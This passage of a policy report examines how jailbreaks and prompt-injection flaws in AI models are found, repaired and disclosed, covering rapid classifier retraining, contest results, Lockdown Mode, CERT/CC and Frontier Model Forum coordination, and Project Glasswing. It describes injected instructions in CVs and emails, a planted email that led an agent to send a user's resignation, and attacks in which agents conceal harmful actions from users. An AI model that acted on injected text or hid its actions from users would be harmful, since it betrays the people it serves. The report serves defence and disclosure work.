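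3. Another AI component checks the examples and keeps mostly those that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, which takes about three hours.
4. The system trains a new classifier in about six hours and tests it on the new threat and on earlier ones.
5. If the new version passes, it replaces the old one. If it falls slightly short, the system trains it further, which takes about eight more hours. After two failures, people take over.

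The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did it by hand. If attackers find the same jailbreak once a week on average, cutting the repair from 90 hours to 24 raises the chance of finishing before they find it from 59% to 87%. In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language for which the AI models could not write good training data.

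This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because the threats came from real customers. But timing starts when staff confirm a threat, and attackers may have been using it for some time by then. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor. The system also handles only single exchanges, so it does not cover jailbreaks that develop over several exchanges. An operator can also train it to block whatever they dislike. One of the six "threats" was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a category that a government could define to suit itself.

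*GuardrailAgent* (2026) removes people from the process. It searches for newly published jailbreak collections and research papers at intervals the user sets, such as weekly or monthly, and adds them to its defences. It can therefore learn only about published attacks. It also evaluates collections partly by their popularity, which an attacker might exploit by promoting a misleading one. Ming and colleagues keep the human check partly to prevent this kind of poisoning, and the check seems worth the two hours of staff time it takes.

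### Why prompt injection has no general fix

Rapid response works best when attacks of one kind resemble each other. Prompt injection is harder to repair because it exploits a basic feature of how language models read. David C explains the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

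In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box on a website that should hold only data, such as a name. A badly written site runs the command. The fix is to send the site's own command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. After years of break-ins, website builders widely adopted this method, and such attacks are now rare.

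A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, and it predicts what should come next. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant, nothing inside the model marks that instruction as data. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling outside text or training the model to give it less weight, but neither method guarantees that the model will ignore an instruction in that text. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Filtering for known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

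Contest results are consistent with this view. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave it out of its final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

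Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate, so they did not seem to be running out. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, which suggests a weakness in how such models follow instructions rather than a mistake by one company. The contest made attacks easier than usual, since participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack. But at a success rate of 0.5%, someone who could plant 200 different attacks would still expect one to work.

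The models in that contest date from 2025. Gray Swan, which runs the contest, has held further rounds in 2026, including in June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Repeating the contest makes sense because a defence that stops last year's attacks may do badly against new ones.

Developers can make prompt injection attacks rarer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to fool the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker can try each idea in a simulation first and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one test, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted by the attacker led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and gave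 it to all Atlas users. Even so, the company says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

A developer who cannot stop an agent from being fooled can still limit the damage. David C recommends controls that do not depend on a language model's judgement. He also recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more permissions than that person would. A company would not let a stranger send files from its account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to send them. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

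OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting of this kind for organisations in February, and the company began extending it to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The setting also turns off agent mode, which lets ChatGPT act on the user's behalf, and deep research, which compiles long reports from the web. These limits apply no matter what an attacker gets the model to attempt.

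The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks this is the right place to intervene. To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an AI system that can see private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Removing the ability to send information out usually reduces the system's usefulness the least. Willison adds that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

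Lockdown Mode's protection is also narrower than its name suggests. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and that data may still leak through apps that remain switched on. The setting does not affect the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A lawyer who summarises a contract with Lockdown Mode on is safer from data theft, but the other side could still manipulate the summary through instructions hidden in the contract.

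### Hosted models, open weights and older versions

The Atlas update reached every user without anyone having to install it. This is the great advantage of a hosted model, because many ordinary programs stay exposed long after a patch is ready while users are slow to install it. But a hosted model may reach customers through several services. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic restored it on its own services first, and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow.

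A fix may also not reach products built on older versions of a model. A company may keep using an old version because a new one could behave differently in its product. If the developer fixes a jailbreak by training a new version, the old one stays vulnerable. A classifier can protect both versions if the developer applies it to both, but a probe must be retrained for each. The developer can also retire the old version, but customers then have to test their products again. The developer should at least tell customers which versions a fix covers.

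Open-weight models are the hardest to repair because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to switch to it. Transluce may therefore permanently withhold details of a dangerous weakness in an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a hosted model could fix the weakness before the details came out. Open-weight developers have to do most of their repairs before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, but a user can still supply the missing knowledge later.

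Many companies download a copy of an open model that someone else has trained further for a particular task, and this extra training can weaken the original safeguards without anyone noticing. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han, 2026) offers a small file that adjusts the weights of such a copy to restore some of the original model's safety. A company can load the file without retraining the model and remove it if it causes trouble. The same file works on many copies within one family of models. For copies of Alibaba's Qwen models, it recovered about 36% of the average loss across safety and usefulness, but improvements in safety came with noticeably worse results on other measures. The file can help a careful company, but it can't protect against someone who chooses not to load it.

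### Checking that a fix works

An engineer can read the changed code in ordinary software and see why an attack no longer works, but testers have to judge a model's repair mainly by attacking the repaired model. Rerunning the reported prompts is a necessary start, but a developer can pass that test by blocking those exact prompts and leaving the weakness in place.

Testers keep some examples back so that they can check the repair later. Transluce's disclosure policy, for instance, promises developers representative examples that they can reproduce, but lets Transluce withhold some of the attack wording for this purpose. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts that exploit one weakness and gives the developer 40. If the repair blocks all 40 but half of the other 60 still work, the developer has blocked particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Results from Peng and colleagues suggest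 that withholding prompts need not slow the repair much, because a single example of each kind was enough to block most similar attacks.

Contest organisers do something similar. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. They kept most of the other attacks private, gave each developer the data on its own models, and offered to run the full test for others. Publishing everything would have helped attackers and let any developer train its model to pass the test.

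Even if none of the 60 hidden prompts works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. To support a claim such as Anthropic's 99%, a tester would need about 300 attempts without a success. The attempts should also be varied, because 300 versions of one sentence show little about other wordings. Ming and colleagues also tested their repaired classifier on attacks they had reproduced from other researchers' papers. It scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms.

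Counting false alarms is essential. On one new kind of jailbreak, Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful requests but also blocked 67% of harmless requests written in the same style. A test made up only of attacks would not have revealed those false alarms. After the repair, the classifier caught about 98% of the harmful requests and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones.

A repair can also undo an earlier one. Sangfor's system rejects a new version if its score on any earlier threat drops by more than five points. A developer protecting against biological weapons should probably allow a much smaller drop. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards one at a time, to find the weak ones, and then together, because safeguards that work alone may fail in combination.

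An outside tester also needs access to the version that customers will use. The UK's AI Security Institute lacked that access when OpenAI repaired GPT-5.5. When a hidden attack gets through, the tester has to show it to the developer so the developer can fix the problem. The attack is then no longer secret, so the tester needs a new one for the next check.

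## Informing several developers at once and deciding when to publish

A repair protects only the customers of the company that made it. If the same jailbreak works on a rival's model, attackers can still use it there, and the rival may not learn about the jailbreak until it is attacked. Someone has to decide which other companies to warn, how long to keep the details from the public, and what to publish if no repair is possible.

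### Why one flaw affects many developers

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel write that a flaw in one AI system is often present in others like it. Developers train their models in similar ways and partly on the same public text, so the models tend to share weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed attack prompts on open-weight models and tried them on commercial models whose workings they could not see. The prompts succeeded 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Because the same attack can work on one model and rarely on another, each developer has to test a reported attack on its own models.

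Developers also share components. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, including parts of a chatbot's answers. CERT/CC had spent about four months coordinating the response with the chip makers.

Carnegie Mellon University warns that a flaw in one model can turn up in dozens of products built on it. Longpre and Appel add that companies often put general-purpose models into their products without telling the public, so it is hard to list everyone who needs a warning.

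### Why competitors seldom pass reports on

Finders often report a flaw to only one company. That company could warn the others, but it has little to gain. It would be doing unpaid work for its competitors and admitting that someone had broken its safeguards. The warning would also leave a written record, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who worry that records of known risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

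Trade secrets are another obstacle, because a developer explaining why a jailbreak worked might have to describe how its safety classifier makes decisions. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between ordinary vulnerability disclosure and AI security, lists protecting intellectual property in models and data among the hard problems. It is also unclear who is responsible for some vulnerabilities, and which details other developers need in order to recognise the same weakness in their own systems.

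The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information about vulnerabilities. Its members would benefit from these protections, but the request is reasonable as long as a company can't escape liability for a known flaw just by telling a competitor about it.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes an early pilot in which Anthropic and other AI companies would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic linked the pilot to the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House.

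### CERT/CC and the Vultron protocol

CERT/CC already coordinates AI cases, with help from an AI security response team at the same institute. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A neutral body can therefore handle a jailbreak that affects competitors, although CERT/CC cannot make them fix it.

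In a 2024 paper on CERT/CC's AI cases, Allen Householder and colleagues there concluded that the ordinary disclosure process can be adapted to AI systems, which are still software, but that many people in AI are unfamiliar with it. *Position* argues that methods borrowed from cybersecurity are "doomed to fail". The two papers disagree partly because they address different flaws. The ordinary process worked for LeftoverLocals, where engineers could identify the affected chips and change their software. It can also get a jailbreak report to several companies, but it helps less in deciding when a partial repair is good enough.

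Keeping track of a case gets harder with every company involved. Householder designed a protocol called Vultron for this purpose, and CERT/CC developed it partly with money from CISA. Householder's 2022 report for the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC, divides a case into three sets of facts:

- **Each party's handling of the report.** A company may have received the report, judged it valid or invalid, accepted it for work, deferred it or closed it.
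- **The embargo.** All parties share one embargo, which somebody has proposed, or which is active, under revision or over.
- **The state of the vulnerability.** These are the six yes-or-no facts from CERT/CC's model. Each vendor has its own answers about whether it knows of the flaw and has a fix, while the answers about publication and attacks are the same for everyone.

Suppose a jailbreak works on models from three developers. The first has deployed a new filter, the second is still testing the report, and the third has rejected it as invalid. One embargo can cover all three. If a stranger then posts the jailbreak online, the embargo ends for all of them, whether or not the second developer is ready. The participants would not start a new embargo, because there would be nothing left to keep secret.

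Vultron also has a sensible rule for disagreements about timing. If one company proposes 30 days and another 90, the participants should accept 30 and then negotiate an extension. This gives them an agreement from the start, and the company that wants more time has to make a case for it.

Vultron records whether a fix is ready as yes or no, which suits a software patch better than a filter that stops 99% of attacks. Developers using Vultron for jailbreaks would need to agree on what share of attacks a filter must stop to count as a fix. No AI developer is known to use Vultron so far.

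### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies have a private arrangement of their own. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as details of people trying to break into or manipulate a model
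- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the sharing mechanism was in place among six firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

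A shared collection of jailbreaks is useful because each member can run it against its own models. But outsiders do not know how many reports the members have exchanged, how quickly they exchanged them, or whether any model became safer as a result. The full agreement is not public either, as a commenter notes in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Companies could publish a yearly count of reports and repairs without revealing any attack methods.

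The agreement also does not cover non-member developers such as SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests. The companies that would benefit most from a warning may therefore be outside the agreement.

### Two proposals for a coordinating centre

Longpre and Appel, summarising a paper by 34 authors, including people from Google, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, describe a Disclosure Coordination Center that would cover all kinds of flaws. The centre would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including suppliers of training data, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set the period before publication and help settle requests for more time. People who report flaws would include figures on how often a bad output appears, to help each recipient judge whether its own system has the same problem.

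Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would focus on jailbreaks. It would verify submitters' identities and rate every report on the same scale, with outside specialists assessing dangerous answers. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Developers could train their classifiers on its secure collection of examples. After the embargo, the finder could publish under their own name and would receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long they took to fix.

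Neither the clearinghouse nor the broader centre exists. FLARE-AI can send a report to several recipients, including CERT/CC, but it does not rate reports, pay finders or manage an embargo. The clearinghouse would need more money and more trust from developers than the centre, because it would hold working attacks on their products. Anyone who broke into it could steal jailbreaks for many models, so it should delete or lock away details that developers no longer need.

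Both proposals also risk leaks. If each company that hears about a flaw has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five companies and 64% with 50. The 2% figure is invented, but the example suggests that a coordinator should not send every detail to everyone. Model developers need the prompts to train a filter. An app maker may only need to know to switch off a feature, and the coordinator can wait to tell it until the model developers have had a few days to work.

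### CVE numbers and AI registries

Many AI flaws never get a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but generally only to important, exploitable ones in software that it distributes. An equally serious flaw on its own servers, such as a bug in ChatGPT, usually would not get a number. OpenAI's policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour.

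Other companies assign CVE numbers to a wider range of vulnerabilities. In 2025 Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a prompt injection vulnerability that could have leaked a company's files through the hosted assistant Copilot, although customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's practice is better for customers because they may need to know that their data was exposed, even when there is no patch to install. OpenAI's rule makes sense if CVE numbers are only meant to alert people to patches they need to install.

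*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* reports on a team of AI agents that sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The agents classed 1.57% as related to AI. About two thirds of these were conventional flaws in the software that AI products depend on, and the rest, about 670 records, involved attacks on AI models. A small error rate could account for nearly all of those 670, because wrongly putting one in 200 ordinary records in that category would produce almost as many.

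The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) was set up to cover problems that CVE tends to miss, including bias and poor performance. Contributors describe a weakness, and each entry gets its own identifier. AVID separates general vulnerabilities from reports, which document a particular case with evidence. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. It adds that AVID concentrates on weaknesses from a system's development and does not cover deployment or operation.

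The AI Incident Database mainly records events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, and it groups news reports about the same event. Developers can use it to learn how similar products have failed. But it depends heavily on public reports, so it is a poor source of early warnings about jailbreaks that nobody has used yet.

### How long to wait before publishing a flaw in an AI system

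Transluce generally publishes a security vulnerability in a public AI system no later than 60 days after notifying the developer. The two can agree to extend this deadline if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the vulnerability. If other models may have the same weakness, Transluce may also notify their developers and the platforms that host them. When it publishes, Transluce leaves out personal information and some dangerous details, though it may give developers more detail than it gives the public.

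Transluce also may withhold advance notice from a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This protects Transluce and gives developers a reason to treat finders better. However, the developer's users, who had no part in its conduct, would be exposed if Transluce published a working attack without warning the developer. A finder who fears retaliation could have CERT/CC notify the developer instead.

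Transluce's 60-day limit is shorter than Project Zero's 90 days but still very long for a jailbreak of a hosted model. If attackers find the jailbreak once a week on average, they are almost certain to find it within 60 days. The limit helps prevent indefinite secrecy. But OpenAI and Sangfor have repaired some flaws within about a day, so developers should aim to block the worst jailbreaks within days.

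When a jailbreak affects several developers, the embargo also has to allow for the slower ones. If the fastest developer publishes how it fixed the problem after two days, attackers may work out the jailbreak and use it on the others. The coordinator could give every developer the same short deadline for a temporary filter, then give each more time for a more thorough repair. If one company does nothing, the others should not have to stay silent for months because of it.

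### Flaws that AI finds in other software

AI companies have announced different deadlines for flaws that their models find in other people's software. These policies don't apply to jailbreaks or other weaknesses in the companies' own models.

Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will normally publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or sooner if a patch comes out first. These limits apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, and the limit for flaws reported earlier is 90 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days. If nobody answers a report within 15 days, it aims to involve an outside coordinator.

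OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publishing vulnerabilities. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company left the timeline open because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, that might take longer to repair. The policy still allows OpenAI to publish without the vendor's consent in some cases, such as when there is credible evidence of attacks or the vendor does not respond.

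In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a separate process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. The software's maintainers and their partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix.
2. Selected organisations get early notice. For example, a hosting company may test a temporary defence.
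3. The group brings in governments.
4. When the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

The maintainers decide which organisations to tell about a flaw before it is made public. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant receives only the details it needs. The group reconsiders when to publish if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public patch reveals it or a stalled repair puts users at greater risk.

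| Policy | Flaws covered | Normal limit before publication | Reasons to change the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in public AI systems | 60 days | A good-faith repair in progress, if both sides agree |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Flaws it finds in others' software | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | Up to 14 more days for a repair in progress; 7 days in all if attacks have begun |
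| OpenAI, ordinary flaws | Flaws it finds in others' software | None | Attacks, no response, or too little action by the vendor |
| OpenAI, five-stage plan | Critical flaws in widely used software | None yet; OpenAI has asked for advice | A leak, attacks, a revealing patch or a stalled repair |

OpenAI based its plan on a two-month effort, described in its *Patch the Planet*, to fix two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. If two groups of defenders could find the same flaw, attackers might have found it too, which is why companies want to move faster.

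The PHP embargo held for most of those two months, but Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process broke down at disclosure. Companies hurried to install patches on 21 October, and many sites had gone offline beforehand as a precaution. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run PHP, so many people had to act at once.

An embargo can also fail even if no one leaks the report. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Open-source projects often leave such clues because they develop fixes in public. Madhavapeddy concludes that projects need to patch and release faster.

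The formula for one flaw supports shorter deadlines when attackers search quickly. If attackers would find a flaw about once a year on average, cutting the secret period from 90 to 30 days lowers their chance of finding it in that time from 22% to 8%. If they search ten times faster, the same cut lowers the chance from 92% to 56%. In both cases, users benefit only if the fix is ready when the secret period ends.

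Maintainers may not manage that. By early November, as far as Anthropic knew, the 680 open-source projects it had contacted had patched only about one in eight of the flaws it reported. A shorter deadline would push some maintainers to act sooner, but Anthropic could end up publishing flaws that overworked volunteers had not yet fixed. To reduce this risk, the company says it will suggest fixes where it can and agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. It will also normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details. Akrites, a shared response team for important open-source projects, could help too. The Linux Foundation launched it in June with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Policy Pulse*.

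### Publishing when no fix exists

Publishing a flaw that nobody can repair may still help people protect themselves. A company that learns its email assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection can stop the assistant from sending messages. A rival developer can test its own product for the same weakness. The news may also lead customers to leave or the developer to withdraw the product. But attackers also learn about the flaw, and they may act before users do.

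The effect of publishing a flaw depends on how many users protect themselves and how much attacks increase. Suppose 10,000 companies use an agent with an unfixable flaw, and attackers would break into 2% of them in the next year if it stayed secret. Publication raises the rate to 10% among companies that are still exposed. If half the companies switch off the risky feature, the number of victims rises from 200 to 500. If 90% switch it off, the number falls to 100. When publication raises the break-in rate fivefold, it reduces the number of victims only if more than 80% of users protect themselves.

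These numbers are invented, but a response above 80% would be unusual. Most operators warned directly about Heartbleed did not patch during that experiment. A developer that hosts the product can do much better by switching the feature off for everyone.

Helping rival developers is a weaker reason to publish, because a finder or coordinator can warn them privately. Users are harder to reach privately, but they usually need to know only which products are affected, what could happen and what to switch off, so it is usually best to publish a warning and keep the method secret. Even a warning carries some risk. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and details that help users may also help an attacker's AI agent.

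Secrecy also protects less when a flaw is easy to find. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack prompts before publishing them in 2023, although no complete fix existed. They argued that the method was straightforward and that any determined team could have discovered it. Publication let other researchers test defences against a real attack, but it also gave the method to people who would never have developed it themselves. Their argument for publishing is much weaker for a jailbreak that took specialists months to find and helps with biological weapons, because keeping it secret could delay attackers for a long time.

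Warning a platform that hosts a flawed open-weight model may still help, because the platform can add a filter or remove the model. Copies on private computers stay vulnerable, so Transluce's exception for information that would mainly help attackers is justified. A finder who uses such an exception should still tell the public that the weakness exists, if that can be done safely, and set a date to reconsider withholding the rest, because secrecy mainly hinders defenders if attackers already have the method by then.

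## Letting defenders patch first: restricted release and government clearinghouses

In 2026 Anthropic and then the US government tried on a large scale to give defenders a head start over attackers. Both efforts concern ordinary software flaws that AI models find, not jailbreaks or other flaws in the models themselves. Even so, they are the largest test so far of whether people can fix AI-discovered flaws before attackers exploit them.

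### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company decided not to sell it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed in OpenBSD for 27 years, despite its developers' careful checking, and let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

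Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair important software, an approach that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls differential access. The launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of these organisations supply power, water, healthcare or communications.

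Partners search their own code and fix what they find, so few details are public. Anthropic itself searches open-source software. Claude first lists possible vulnerabilities. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each one, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends findings directly, without this check, to maintainers who prefer that.

Anthropic also publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered them since publishing it.

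### From findings to patches

The partners' results are impressive but hard to check. In May, the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the partners' software. In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes that the data came from a survey of only some partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. These totals do not show how many flaws the partners fixed. The clearest example of repair is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

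Anthropic publishes figures for each step of this process for open-source software. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The outside firms had reviewed about one in six of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 findings after an outside review and 3,225 without one. Maintainers had patched 629, less than 2% of the candidates.

By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws. Anthropic explained at the time that most reports were still recent and that it expected many more patches soon. The number of patches has risen since then, but the number of reports has risen about as fast.

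There are too few people to patch the flaws. Severe ones took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies using Claude Security, a product for scanning their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They could assign paid staff rather than having to persuade a volunteer at another organisation.

The outside firms have confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic has reported after their review. Some are duplicates or flaws that other people have already fixed, but Anthropic acknowledges that many others are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. At the rate RAND measured for secret exploits, other people would find about 60 of the 4,100 within three months. At the rate for Android, they would find about 800.

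Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the project since it began and thinks the results fall well short of the publicity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, the number that Anthropic's public ledger of hashes marked as fixed in November. This is probably too low, because the ledger seems to omit most new fixes. Its count had risen by only 15 since September, while the total on Anthropic's dashboard had risen by 208. But outsiders cannot check the dashboard total until Anthropic reconciles it with the ledger. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that the company withheld details and asked people to trust it instead.

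The evidence on severity in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) is more damaging. Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical, but the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service for open-source projects, rated six as low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine. Curl is unusually well checked, so other projects may get better reports. The outside firms' 94% confirmation rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

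Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 CVE-numbered flaws that Garrity attributes to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a reason to doubt the danger, but the number could be low either because attackers never wanted the flaws or because a head start let defenders repair them in time.

### How much of the gain came from the model

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and supported part of Anthropic's account. It combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's testers at AISI, also reports a clear improvement, especially in simulated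 attacks with many steps.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a large increase in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When Mythos Preview searched curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, it found only one flaw, which was low-severity. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage here is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter.

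If that is right, other organisations could have done much of the searching with models already on sale, without waiting for an invitation from Anthropic. Restricting Mythos Preview would then mainly have kept attackers from using it to build exploits while defenders worked, which is a good reason for a restricted release.

### A private company choosing who gets protected

Anthropic chose its partners itself, looking for organisations whose code many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of the June group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is sensible because a fix at Microsoft or in Linux protects people well beyond the partner organisations. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have also invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and early access gave partners a commercial advantage over rivals whose products were not searched for vulnerabilities.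 A company that makes hospital software for a small country might need help more and have much less chance of getting it.

Anthropic had no neutral body that could choose who got access, and releasing the model to everyone would have given it to attackers too. The company acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such capabilities, and suggests that an independent body might be best placed to run the work in the long term. Anthropic could at least have published its selection rules in April and let organisations appeal.

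Since then Anthropic has widened access in ways that depend less on personal selection. In October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its checks. In a test of 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 in the defensive tier and none in the tier for authorised attack testing. Another approach is to share a model's findings without sharing the model. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security now does this with the newer Claude Mythos 5, which scans customers' own code. A small company can benefit without Anthropic having to trust it with a hacking tool, as long as Anthropic checks that the company owns the code.

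### What a head start can do for flaws in AI

A few weeks' lead helps little if repairs are slow. In the earlier example, where AI helps both sides search ten times faster, a 30-day lead raises the chance that the fix comes first from 45% to 86% when repairs take two weeks, but only from 6% to 13% when they take 90 days.

Restricted release should therefore work well for jailbreaks of a hosted model, since a developer can often deploy a new filter within days. The developer would give selected testers the finished model and its safeguards before launch, and fix the problems they find. It can also try the safeguards on a less dangerous model first, as Anthropic planned to do with a Claude Opus model before releasing anything as capable as Mythos Preview. Because the developer controls the whole repair, it would mostly avoid Glasswing's problem with volunteer maintainers.

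Biological misuse is a much harder case. When a model can find software flaws, defenders can use the same model to find and fix them. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, defenders would not know which pathogen to prepare for. A head start of a few weeks would also make almost no difference to vaccine development, since even the first COVID-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

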